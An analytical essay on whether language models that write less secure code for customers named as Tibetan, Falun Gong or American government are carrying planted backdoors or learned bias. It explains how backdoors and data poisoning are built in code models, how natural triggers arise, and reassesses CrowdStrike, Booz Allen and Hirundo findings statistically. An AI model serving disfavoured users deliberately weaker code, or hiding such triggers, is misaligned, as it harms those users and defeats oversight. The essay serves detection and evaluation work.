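# Telling planted identity-conditioned behavior in language models from bias learned in training

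## The question and the rival explanations

The American security firm CrowdStrike reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt named no customer. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

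Such a gap is a disparity, a measured difference in a model's output between inputs that differ only in one cue or topic. The word "Tibet" is an identity cue here, meaning anything in the input that suggests who the user is or whom the work serves, such as a name, dialect, nationality, or employer. The question is where the disparity came from. It is planted behavior if someone intended the model to behave this way, and learned bias if training produced the difference without anyone intending it.

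The distinction may seem academic to a customer. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, calls a model of this kind a "sleeper agent" and adds that the customer receives the same weaker app "whatever the cause". (His company, Hirundo, sells a service that removes political alignment from models.) That is reasonable advice for a buyer, but a government that wants to accuse a developer of sabotage needs to know the cause. So does an engineer who wants to repair the model, because someone who planted a behavior can hide it better next time. Yet writers easily move from reporting the disparity to suggesting a motive. In *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen concedes that it has no proof of intentional flaws, but in the same summary it refers to "this level of tradecraft" and calls for a ban. CrowdStrike was more careful,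 saying that it lacked the information to determine the cause and thought deliberate training for insecure code unlikely.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text and program code, most of which no human at the company has read. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers, ratings and rewards to teach the model how to respond, including what to refuse. Some developers then publish the weights, known as open weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines, but they do not usually publish the training data. CrowdStrike ran the published weights of R1 directly, which rules out a filter in DeepSeek's app or online service as the cause of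 the gap.

The operator of a model can place a standing instruction, the system prompt, before the user's message. CrowdStrike put its cues there. It changed a plain instruction to generate code into one to generate code "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and kept the programming task the same.

The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define it as an intentional construct, known to its builder but not to the end user, that compromises the security the user expects. They break it into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state that the payload opens. One of their examples is a D-Link router that let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a certain string of characters. The string contains the words "joel backdoor" when read backwards, so the intent is clear.

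A trained network has no line of code that an inspector could read to find a backdoor. To build a backdoor into a code model, an attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training examples and pairs it with the desired output. Training on these examples then shifts a great many weights slightly. In ordinary software, Thomas and Francillon call a backdoor deniable if it looks like a bug but one can argue that it was deliberate. They hold that nobody can tell such a backdoor from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone. A backdoor in a language model will nearly always be deniable in this sense.

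A trigger, the input condition that switches a behavior on, can exist without anyone having chosen it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched normally trained code models for such triggers and found them in every model and task they tried. In one case, they renamed a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid", and StarCoder summarized a function that closed an item as one that opened a project. Researchers call these "natural backdoors", though the name can wrongly suggest that someone built them.

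### Six explanations

The most alarming possibility is a covert trigger, meaning that somebody at the developer, perhaps on government orders, trained the model to serve certain groups badly. In a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts listed sabotage under official directives as one of three possible causes. A rise of eight percentage points in flawed programs is ineffective sabotage, because the saboteur cannot know which program will be weak or where. But a saboteur who cared most about deniability would choose an effect of about that size. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported in July 2026 that no solid evidence had ever established a related fear, that Chinese models hide backdoors for stealing users' data.

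Spillover from an open restriction could cause bad code without anyone intending it. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and developers comply through censorship training, which teaches a model to refuse or slant its answers on restricted topics. That training could also make the model's code worse. CrowdStrike found this explanation more plausible and linked it to emergent misalignment, the finding that training on a narrow set of bad examples can produce broadly bad behavior. It hypothesized that R1 learned to associate "Falun Gong" (a spiritual movement that China bans) or "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

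The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* shows what such a leak might look like. It reproduces the written reasoning of the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 on a request for air-defense software. The model recited a rule against military assistance, then wrote the program anyway, with six imports of packages that do not exist. This is a single transcript, and the rule concerns weapons rather than Chinese politics, so ordinary safety training could also trigger the mechanism, if there is one. Luria provides stronger support, reporting that the disparities in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder closed after Hirundo removed the model's political alignment from the weights. This result fits spillover well, but it would also fit a planted behavior that the same edit happened to erase.

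Pretraining text alone can cause a model to write worse code for some groups. Experts quoted by the Post suggested that code from projects in Tibet or Xinjiang may be of lower quality or come from less experienced programmers, and a model that has learned this correlation will reproduce it. They also suggested that a model told that a region is rebellious might infer, without any instruction, that flawed code is wanted. Chen and colleagues traced natural triggers partly to similarly skewed training data and found that training settings mattered little. However, their triggers were variable and function names, and nobody has shown that the name of a people works the same way.

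An outsider might also have poisoned the data without the developer's knowledge. The behavior would then be planted, but the developer would be wrongly accused. Thomas and Francillon describe a similar case in hardware, where manufacturers ship devices without knowing that the third-party software on them contains a backdoor.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model responded to context, sensibly or clumsily. Customers have different needs, and developers want models to take account of them. A model may write a longer program with more functions for a defense customer, which leaves more places for a flaw even if each line is as good as before. The wording of a test can encourage such differences. In part of Booz Allen's study, the American persona worked under two named US security standards, the Chinese persona under a Chinese one, and the neutral persona had no security guidance.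 Context can also lower vulnerability scores. The American model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code with an 18 percent lower score when told that the customer was a US government agency. This is also a disparity by identity cue, but nobody has attributed it to planted behavior.

Finally, the gap may be an artifact of measurement. In the Booz Allen study, refusals left the firm only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score, about 30 percent. Refusals can distort a comparison because they may be more common on some tasks than on others. Suppose a model faces ten easy tasks, on which 10 percent of its programs have flaws, and ten hard ones, on which 40 percent do. Its average flaw rate is 25 percent. If a cue makes the model refuse eight of the easy tasks, the average over the remaining twelve rises to 35 percent, even though its programs are no worse than before.

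These causes can also act together. A model might learn a mild association in pretraining, censorship training might strengthen it, and uneven refusals might then make it look larger in the score.

### Three things that "intent" can mean

Even if the cause of a behavior were fully known, people could still disagree about whether the developer intended it, because they mean different things by "intentional." They may mean that the developer wanted the model to act differently when a certain cue appears, that the developer wanted the resulting harm, or that the developer learned of the harm later and left the behavior in place.

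A dispute over a coding tool, rather than a model, shows that an identity condition can be deliberate while its harm is disputed. Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that users alleged in mid-2026 that Anthropic had secretly put code into its programming tool to identify users in China. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the code was part of an experiment and said it was meant to stop unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A Chinese government database described the mechanism as a backdoor that could send users' location and identity to remote servers without consent.

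Under the spillover explanation, the developer of a censored model similarly intended it to treat Falun Gong as a special case but did not intend the passwords to be insecure. The developer would have intended both if the cause were a covert trigger, and neither if it were an association learned in pretraining.

Whichever of these causes produced the behavior, whether the developer later learned of it is a separate question. Thomas and Francillon note that many manufacturers describe the backdoors in their devices as leftover debugging functions. That may well be how the functions got there, but it does not excuse a company that knew about one and shipped the next version unchanged. DeepSeek has been able to read CrowdStrike's findings since November 2025, so if one of its later models showed the same gap, the company would at least have had the chance to know.

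Some definitions of a backdoor require more than intent. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, calls a mechanism a backdoor only if it meets three tests, which he labels intent, consent and access. By that standard, an investigator who had proved that a condition was deliberate would still have to show that it met the consent and access tests.

### What each explanation predicts

All six explanations predict a disparity, so the disparity alone is weak evidence of intent. The explanations differ in what else they predict.

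| If the cause is | Other models, same cue | Stronger or weaker cue | Kind of flaw | Inside the model | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert trigger | No gap, except in descendants | Sharp switch at the chosen cue | Narrow, of use to an attacker | Compact, separate pattern | Cue paired with bad code |
| Spillover from a restriction | Gap where developers train the same restriction | Grows with political sensitivity | Diffuse, alongside refusals | Overlap with refusal | Political examples, no bad code |
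| Association from pretraining | Gap in models with similar text | Gradual; related words work too | Like the flaws in the source text | Entangled with normal processing | Skewed text; gap precedes post-training |
| Poisoning by an outsider | Gap wherever the same data went | Sharp switch | Narrow | Compact, separate pattern | Tainted files from outside |
| Response to context | Common, in either direction | Follows relevance to the task | More code, similar flaws per line | Overlap with handling of roles | Nothing unusual |
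| Measurement artifact | Depends on the test | No steady pattern | Changes with the scoring method | No matching pattern | Nothing unusual |

The entries are tendencies, and some have better evidence than others. Those on cue strength and internals have some experimental support. When Chen and colleagues planted triggers in three models that detect defective code, the triggers worked almost every time, whereas natural triggers for the same task worked in 3 to 74 percent of cases. They also compared the internal activations of one model, CodeBERT, on 1,000 pieces of code. Inputs with a planted trigger formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with the rest. Judged by cue strength, the Tibet effect, at eight points, looks much more like learned bias than planted behavior. But the planted triggers in Chen's experiment were meant to be reliable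 and were tested in models far smaller than R1, and an attacker who wanted a modest, deniable effect could train for one.

Older work also gives reason for caution about the internals. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of TrojAI, a contest in finding backdoors, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models contained natural backdoors that contestants could hardly tell from planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show that someone planted it.

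The column on other models already has some data, which no simple explanation fits well. Booz Allen found that vulnerability scores rose by 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5, 5 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro and not at all for Kimi K2.5 when the customer was a US government agency. All four models are Chinese and refused work on topics that Beijing restricts. If censorship training were enough to make code less secure, Kimi's score should have risen too. An order from Beijing to sabotage code would not by itself explain the large differences among the four companies' models.

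The columns are ordered roughly by how easily an outsider can fill them. Anyone can send the same prompts to a second model or vary the cue. Examining a model's internals requires open weights and some skill. Training records could show who inserted a change and when, as version logs can for ordinary software, but developers normally keep them private. An investigator has to start with the bottom row, because if the gap disappears under a second scoring method, there is no gap for the other five explanations to account for.

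## Checking that the difference is real

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 19 and 27.2 percent, come from a much larger experiment. CrowdStrike compiled 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt and sent every combination to the model five times, because a language model picks its words partly at random. That makes 250 programs per version and 30,250 requests per model.

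The lists in the firm's appendix fit a two-part design. Thirteen versions named a particular organization, including CrowdStrike itself. The other 108 combined twelve settings, such as "for a financial institution", "for an industrial control system" or no setting, with nine endings, such as "based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong" or no ending. A second language model then graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

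CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. In some of the refused cases, the reasoning R1 wrote before answering contained a detailed plan for the program, often with system requirements and snippets of code, but its answer was a one-line apology. The firm calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because no outside filter cut the answer off.

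In a follow-up, the firm combined several of the cues in one longer request for a complete web app, which R1 titled "Uyghurs Unchained". The app looked finished, with a sign-up form and a panel for managing accounts, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. R1 stored passwords insecurely in 35 percent of the repeats. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many times it repeated the request or give a matching percentage for the fan club, so the follow-up illustrates the difference more than it measures it.

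### Whether the prompts differ only in the cue

The Tibet prompt differs from the baseline both in naming Tibet and in saying that the code is for an industrial control system. A matched control would differ from the test prompt only in the cue under study, so the right comparison is a prompt that asks for industrial control system code and names no place. The November post does not give a flaw rate for that prompt, but Tom's Hardware had reported one two months earlier in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. According to the article, 22.8 percent of R1's programs for an industrial control system had flaws when the request named no group, and 42.1 percent did when the customer was the Islamic State.

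If the two sets of figures are comparable, 3.8 of the 8.2 percentage points appeared without any mention of Tibet, and mentioning Tibet added only the other 4.4. They may not be comparable, since CrowdStrike could have changed its tasks or scoring between September and November. But 22.8 and 27.2 percent are exactly 57 and 68 programs out of 250, the total that the published design would produce.

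CrowdStrike treats everything it adds to the prompt as irrelevant to the task, so it counts any effect as bias. This is fair for "based in Tibet" when the task is to process a payment, but less fair for the mention of an industrial control system, where a programmer might well make different choices. Apart from the United States, every place or group on CrowdStrike's list is either politically sensitive in China or a terrorist organization. Without a comparison such as "based in Nepal", nobody can tell whether the model responds to Tibet's politics or to any small and distant place.

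Booz Allen used the same sentence pattern, with better controls, in its May 2026 study of four Chinese models and one American model. It tested eight tasks under 27 conditions, including a football fan club, a hobby photographer and a local restaurant. It also wrote political requests in two versions, one about China and one about Russia, to separate reluctance about China from reluctance about American military work.

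The matching failed, however, in the part of the study that used longer personas, because the American persona had security standards to meet and the neutral one did not. Security instructions can greatly change the result. Secure Code Warrior, a vendor of security rules for AI coding tools, reports from tests of more than 30 models that curated rules cut measured risk by up to 70 percent, while vague instructions did little. The vendor profits from that finding, but even a much smaller effect would exceed a gap of a few points. The mismatch should have made the American persona's code safer, so it could hide a bias against Americans as easily as it could create the appearance of bias.

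Booz Allen did write one well-matched pair, in which two telecom engineers receive nearly identical instructions, but one works to American standards and the other to Chinese ones. The firm published no separate result for this pair. Its headline chart appears to use the short cue, judging by the sample prompt printed with it, so it probably avoids the problem with the personas.

### How large a gap chance could produce

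Even if the word "Tibet" had no effect, two batches of 250 programs would differ somewhat, because the model's output varies from run to run. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant but doesn't publish p-values or name the statistical test it used. The calculations below are therefore reconstructed from its percentages, and CrowdStrike has not endorsed them.

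With 250 programs on each side, 19 against 27.2 percent gives a p-value of about 0.03, which on its own would pass the commonly used significance threshold of 0.05. But CrowdStrike had 120 versions of the prompt to compare with the baseline. If none of them had any effect, about six would still pass by chance, and reporting one of those six would be reporting noise. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This gives a threshold of about 0.0004, and the p-value of the Tibet result is about seventy times higher. When the 27.2 percent is compared with the matched figure of 22.8 percent instead, the p-value is about 0.26, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

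This calculation may understate CrowdStrike's evidence. The Bonferroni correction is strict, and researchers who name their comparison in advance do not need to correct for all the others they could have made. The firm says that political biases were to some extent easy to anticipate, so Tibet was hardly a random find, though the firm registered no prediction. The full data could support a much stronger test. If each place appeared with all twelve settings, there are 3,000 programs for Tibet and 3,000 with no place named. With samples that large, a gap of about three points would remain significant after correcting for all eight places and groups. CrowdStrike's general statement about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong may rest on such a pooled test. If it does, the statement is better supported than the headline figure. The firm could settle this by publishing the pooled rates.

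Five attempts at one task are also not five independent pieces of evidence. If the cue makes R1 worse only at payment pages, all the repeats of those few tasks can go wrong together, so the 250 programs are weaker evidence about programming in general than 250 independent programs would be. On the other hand, both batches used the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison cancels out differences in difficulty and may detect a gap that the simple calculation misses. Finding out which effect is larger would require results broken down by task, which CrowdStrike's post does not include.

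Booz Allen has less data for each combination of settings. Its five models, eight tasks, 27 conditions and two languages make 2,160 combinations, before counting the personas and the political requests. The firm made 3,389 runs, according to its technical appendix. (The main document gives the figure as "more than 2,800 trials" and does not explain the difference.) It repeated key tests up to 15 times, so it can have run many of the others only once or not at all.

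The headline chart compares vulnerability scores with and without the statement that the customer was an American government agency. The changes range from a 130 percent rise for Qwen3-Coder to an 18 percent fall for Claude Opus 4.6, but the chart covers only one task, an internal admin console. Booz Allen gives no margin of error for any of these changes and does not say how many programs each bar represents.

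To get a rough sense of the noise, suppose that each bar compares two sets of 15 programs and that the neutral set contains 15 flaws. A rise of 130 percent, the figure for Qwen3-Coder, would mean about 35 flaws in the other set, which chance would rarely produce (p below 0.01). A rise of 20 percent, the figure for MiniMax M2.5, would mean 18 flaws, and chance would produce a gap that large about seven times in ten. Chance could just as easily explain the smaller changes for DeepSeek and Claude. Even the Qwen3-Coder result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because flaws come in clusters. For example, a program that never checks whether a user is logged in may be vulnerable on every page.

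On these assumptions, Booz Allen has evidence about one Chinese model but presents its finding as applying to three of the four. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) goes further and lists all four as producing significantly more vulnerable code for American government users, including Kimi, whose score did not change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) is more careful and notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one.

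The choice of task is also a problem. Three of the other seven tasks also asked for new software: a payment page, a complete web application and a login system. Booz Allen does not report how the American cue affected them. The choice is harmless if Booz Allen picked the admin console before seeing the results. But if it picked the task with the most striking chart, readers face the same difficulty as with CrowdStrike's 120 comparisons, except that they can't tell how many comparisons were made.

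Luria's company, Hirundo, repeated a single task far more often than the other two firms. Luria had Qwen3-Coder-30B build a web service where users sign up, log in and store a secret. The model built it 190 times for an American defense contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. The task comes from BaxBench, an open benchmark that attacks each finished app with ready-made exploits. Luria describes the American contractor's apps as 19 percent more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. The raw rates were 70 and 59 percent, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*.

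With 190 apps on each side, the p-value is about 0.02 (again not the company's own calculation). Luria also highlights two other gaps. The Hong Kong group's apps were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, in a smaller test with 70 apps per prompt. The three gaps do not all use the same outcome or comparison group. Four kinds of customer and two outcomes allow twelve comparisons, and the security instruction adds at least two more. A p-value of 0.02 would not remain significant after correcting for even the three gaps Luria reported. In his favor, Booz Allen had already reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for an American government customer, so the first comparison was an obvious one to plan.

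Luria also reports that all three gaps disappeared after Hirundo modified the model, but the sample is too small for this to be strong confirmation. The original gap of 11 points has a standard error of about 5 points, and so does the gap in the modified model. Even if the second gap were exactly zero, the change would have a p-value of about 0.11. A gap picked because it was large also tends to shrink when it is measured again, whether or not the model has changed. Hirundo could have checked for this by running the original model a second time, or by testing a copy with an unrelated edit of similar size. By 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team (*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, 2026).

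### How the code is scored

CrowdStrike could not have people read tens of thousands of programs, so it used a language model as the judge. To check the judge, a human annotator graded 85 randomly chosen programs with the same instructions. The judge agreed with the annotator on whether a program was vulnerable in 91 percent of cases (77 of 85). With so few samples, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 95 percent.

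If the judge's error rates are the same whoever the customer is, errors of this size make a real gap look smaller but do not create one. For example, if the judge flags 91 percent of flawed programs and wrongly flags 9 percent of sound ones, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as about eight.

Errors that depend on the cue are more dangerous. The customer's name often ends up in the code, as in the title "Uyghurs Unchained", and the judge is a language model that may have learned its own associations with such names. Suppose it wrongly flags 9 percent of sound programs in general but 18 percent of those that mention Tibet. An apparent gap of about eight points would result even if R1 had written equally good code for both customers. A check of 85 programs spread over 121 prompt versions cannot detect this, because it covers fewer than one program per version. CrowdStrike does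 not say whether it removed names from the code before grading.

Kroiz and Singh ran into the scoring problem when they tried to reproduce the result. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, they took two of CrowdStrike's prominent cues and a control, and ran each on 20 tasks with five repeats. Their judge used the same scale of 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference. They then replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program was open to SQL injection (a way of smuggling commands into a database), and got the same result. They also tried 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set developed by Meta and CrowdStrike, and again found no noticeable difference. That test set uses static analysis, in which a program searches the code for known dangerous patterns, so it needs no language model as judge.

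Their other attempt tested general programming ability. R1 solved ordinary coding problems as usual even when the prompt described the customer as a company that wanted to spread Falun Gong's ideology and take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

This is the only independent attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's test among the studies discussed here, but it is too small to refute the original. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 percent, a test would reach significance about 28 percent of the time with 100 programs per condition and about 64 percent of the time with 282. Kroiz and Singh warn that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. They name the model only as DeepSeek-R1, a name that people also use for the smaller models trained on R1's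 answers.

A reader of their published data noticed that the judge had marked 85 percent of R1's programs as vulnerable with no cue, against CrowdStrike's 19 percent. Kroiz replied that they had counted any grade of 3 or above as vulnerable, and that the tasks might be too hard or the judge's instructions poor. The reader then looked through the programs and concluded that the judge was right about how insecure they were. CrowdStrike does not say which grades it counted as vulnerable. A baseline of 85 percent leaves little room for a cue to raise the rate. The change in odds that raises 19 percent to 27.2 percent would raise 85 percent only to about 90 percent, and a test with 100 programs per condition would usually fail to detect that increase.

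Static analysis avoids the judge's prejudices but misses some kinds of flaws. It easily finds a password written into the code, which was one of the flaws in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, but it is poor at detecting that a program has no login check, because there is no dangerous code to find. Booz Allen reports that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws it found. If a cue mainly produces flaws that static analysis misses, one would expect the CyberSecEval result even if the cue has a real effect.

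Hirundo's method of attacking the running app is the most convincing of the four, because an exploit either works or fails regardless of whether the customer's name is in a page title. But it finds only the weaknesses that someone wrote an attack for, and it needs a working app. BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass a full check of their functions. Luria counted every app that could sign up users and log them in, because the stricter rule would have excluded most of the apps that such a small model writes. That choice is sensible, but if the model produces broken apps more often for one customer, either rule leaves groups of apps that aren't comparable.

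### Programs that the models refused to write

Refusals cause the same problem on a larger scale. In the September figures, R1 refused 61 percent of requests on behalf of the Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware. The reported flaw rate of 42.1 percent can't come from 250 programs, since 105 flawed programs would be 42.0 percent and 106 would be 42.4 percent. But 40 out of 95 is 42.1 percent, and 95 is close to the number of programs left if R1 refused 61 percent of 250 requests. CrowdStrike probably excluded the refused requests when it calculated the rate.

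If so, the most dramatic figure, 42.1 percent, is based on 95 programs, less than half of the 250 the design implies. The gap between 42.1 and 22.8 percent still has a p-value of about 0.0004, right at the corrected threshold. But the calculation assumes that the 95 programs represent the full set of tasks, and they may not. If R1 had written the missing 155 programs and 11 percent of them had been flawed, the overall rate would have been 22.8 percent, leaving no gap. For that to happen, R1 would have had to refuse mainly the tasks it does well. Nobody outside CrowdStrike can judge how likely this is without knowing which tasks R1 refused.

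The direction of the difference can also depend on whether flaws are counted per request or per program produced. Of 250 requests for the Islamic State, about 40 would have produced a flawed program, 55 a sound one and 155 nothing. Of 250 requests with no group named, 57 produced a flawed program. The Islamic State would have received fewer flawed programs per request, but a larger share of the programs it received would have been flawed.

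Booz Allen scored only 30 percent of its runs and attributes this to refusals, but they can hardly be the whole reason. Help Net Security lists the refusal rates on politically sensitive tasks as 80 percent for MiniMax M2.5, 54 for Qwen3-Coder, 32 for Kimi K2.5, 8 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 2 for Claude, an average of 35 percent. Even if every run had involved a sensitive task and the runs had been spread evenly over the models, refusals would have removed only about a third of them, not 70 percent. Some of the missing runs may be audits, where the model looks for flaws in existing code and writes no program to score. But the firm does not give the breakdown, so a reader cannot tell whether the programs with the American cue and those without it come from the same mix of tasks.

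The same refusal rates contradict another of the firm's claims. Booz Allen says that every Chinese developer's model refused the China version of the firm's paired requests and complied with the Russia version "in all cases", and that the pattern held for all five vendors. The fifth vendor is Anthropic, whose Claude refused 2 percent. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had refused every China version, it would have refused 100 percent of those requests, not 8. The claim would still not match if the 8 percent were an average over both versions. The appendix lists nine pairs and two China requests with no Russian counterpart, so a model that followed the claimed pattern would refuse 11 of 20, or 55 percent. Only Qwen3-Coder comes close to that. Perhaps the firm meant that each model refused each China request at least once in several attempts. That would be a much weaker finding, because a model that refuses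 once in fifteen attempts would count the same as one that always refuses.

### The interests of the firms

All three firms that report a gap have something to sell. CrowdStrike markets a security platform and ends its post by offering a free trial. Booz Allen works for the American government, asks it to ban Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and says it has invested in the tools needed to evaluate such models. Hirundo sells the modification that removed the gap it reported. Claims made in interviews can also be stronger than the research behind them. CrowdStrike's post describes biases and leaves the cause open, but Adam Meyers, who heads the group that did the work, told Cyber Daily that such behavior is "not bias, that's a supply-chain risk".

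An interest of this kind does not make a measurement false, but it matters here because each study's authors had many choices about which cue, task and score to put in the headline, and a security firm has little reason to publish a test that found nothing. Kroiz and Singh had no product to sell, and they published their prompts, the model's answers and the grades, which allowed a stranger to discover the 85 percent baseline within an exchange of comments. Hirundo has released its modified model, so others can repeat that part of its test. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen gave enough detail for others to run similar experiments, but not enough to check the original results.

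### A test that could settle the matter

An investigator testing whether R1 writes worse code for customers in Tibet would first preregister one main comparison, which means writing it down before running anything. The investigator might compare the share of programs with a severe flaw when customers are "based in Tibet" with the share when they are based in several places of similar size and obscurity that have no political meaning in China. The setting, task, prompt length and any security instructions would be the same for both groups. The investigator could still explore many other cues, but would treat any difference found that way as a lead and test it again on new programs.

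The number of programs should depend on the smallest gap worth finding. The figures below give the number needed on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, assuming all programs are independent.

| Flaw rates to tell apart | One planned comparison | One of 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 27.2 percent | about 410 | about 1,000 |
| 22.8 and 27.2 percent | about 1,520 | about 3,690 |

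CrowdStrike had 250 per version. With that sample size, the matched comparison in the second row has about a one in five chance of giving a significant result even if the effect is real.

Adding tasks is a better way to reach these numbers than adding repeats. Suppose the effect of the cue varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 50 tasks, the average effect then has an uncertainty of about two points, nearly half of the 4.4 points in question, and more repeats cannot reduce it. With 300 tasks, it falls below one point. The analysis should treat the task as the unit by calculating the gap within each task and then testing whether the average gap differs from zero. This accounts for the dependence between repeats and also shows whether the effect is general or comes from a handful of tasks.

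Before scoring, the investigator would replace the customer's name and every related word in the code with a neutral placeholder, so that neither a human nor a language model can guess who ordered it. Two methods with different weaknesses should grade every program, for example a set of working exploits and a judge with a separate checklist for each task. Human experts should check a sample of several hundred programs, with equal numbers from each customer, to measure the judge's error rate for each customer. If the two methods disagree about the gap, the disagreement comes from the scoring, and the investigator can't yet draw a conclusion about the model.

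For each customer, the investigator would report the shares of sound programs, flawed programs, programs that do not run, and refusals, and then compare flaw rates on the tasks that the model completed for both customers. If many programs are missing, it helps to state how good or bad they would have had to be to erase the gap, as with the 11 percent in the Islamic State example. If that is implausible, the missing programs are unlikely to explain the gap.

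These checks are inexpensive by the field's standards. The matched Tibet comparison needs about 3,000 programs, a tenth of what CrowdStrike requested from each model. R1's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can run the comparison without DeepSeek's cooperation.

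## Comparing it with the biases of ordinary models

Suppose this test shows that R1 writes worse code for customers in Tibet, by four or five percentage points. That gap would not be suspicious by itself, because ordinary models also treat users differently. Researchers have measured gaps of that size, and some much larger, in American models that nobody suspects of sabotage, after changing only the prompt's dialect or the name, schooling or favorite football team it mentions. Most of these measurements date from 2024 or earlier and concern models that have since been replaced, so they are better evidence of what ordinary training can do than of how any current model behaves.

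### Dialect

Sociolinguists used matched-guise tests to measure such effects long before language models existed. In these tests, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the strictest version, the same person speaks in both recordings, so only the dialect can explain a difference in the judgments.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave each of a set of adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned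 race. They used several wordings, because small changes to a prompt can shift a model's predictions, and repeated the test with tweets whose meanings did not match. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white Americans had also chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models' decisions showed the same prejudice. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8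 percent with standard English.

The second of these gaps is 4.9 points, a relative increase of 21 percent. The Tibet effect, measured against the right control, was 4.4 points, or 19 percent. The outcomes are very different, but if a gap of this size were enough to prove intent, we would have to conclude that GPT-2's developers intended its bias.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether any unusual English would produce the stereotypes. Neither Appalachian English nor text with random errors produced them strongly enough to explain the result. The researchers used a neighboring dialect as a control for a stigmatized one, much as Nepal could be a control for Tibet.

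More recent work shows that dialect bias also occurs in German and in newer models. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German versions. Every model they evaluated associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and reproduced the bias when making decisions about them. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it a sentence in that dialect.

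That last result conflicts with the American one. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested had far more positive associations with African Americans when the prompt named the group than when it only used the dialect. A plausible reason is that developers have worked hard to suppress open racism against African Americans but have hardly considered bias against Bavarians. If so, naming a group reduces bias only where someone has trained the model to be careful about that group. CrowdStrike's cues name their groups, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to have trained its model to be fair to Falun Gong.

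### Names

A name is a weaker cue than a dialect or a stated identity, and the evidence on names is more mixed. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about a named person, such as what to offer for the person's bicycle, what salary to propose, or how likely the person was to win an election. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names that Americans strongly associate with a race and gender, and ran every combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses from GPT-4.

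When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average opening offer of $154 to a seller with a white-sounding name and $74 to one with a Black-sounding name. The average was $226 for names associated with white men and $61 for names associated with Black women. When the prompt included the make, model and year, the averages were $342 for white-sounding names and $338 for Black-sounding names. When it also included a book value of $500, both averages were $394.

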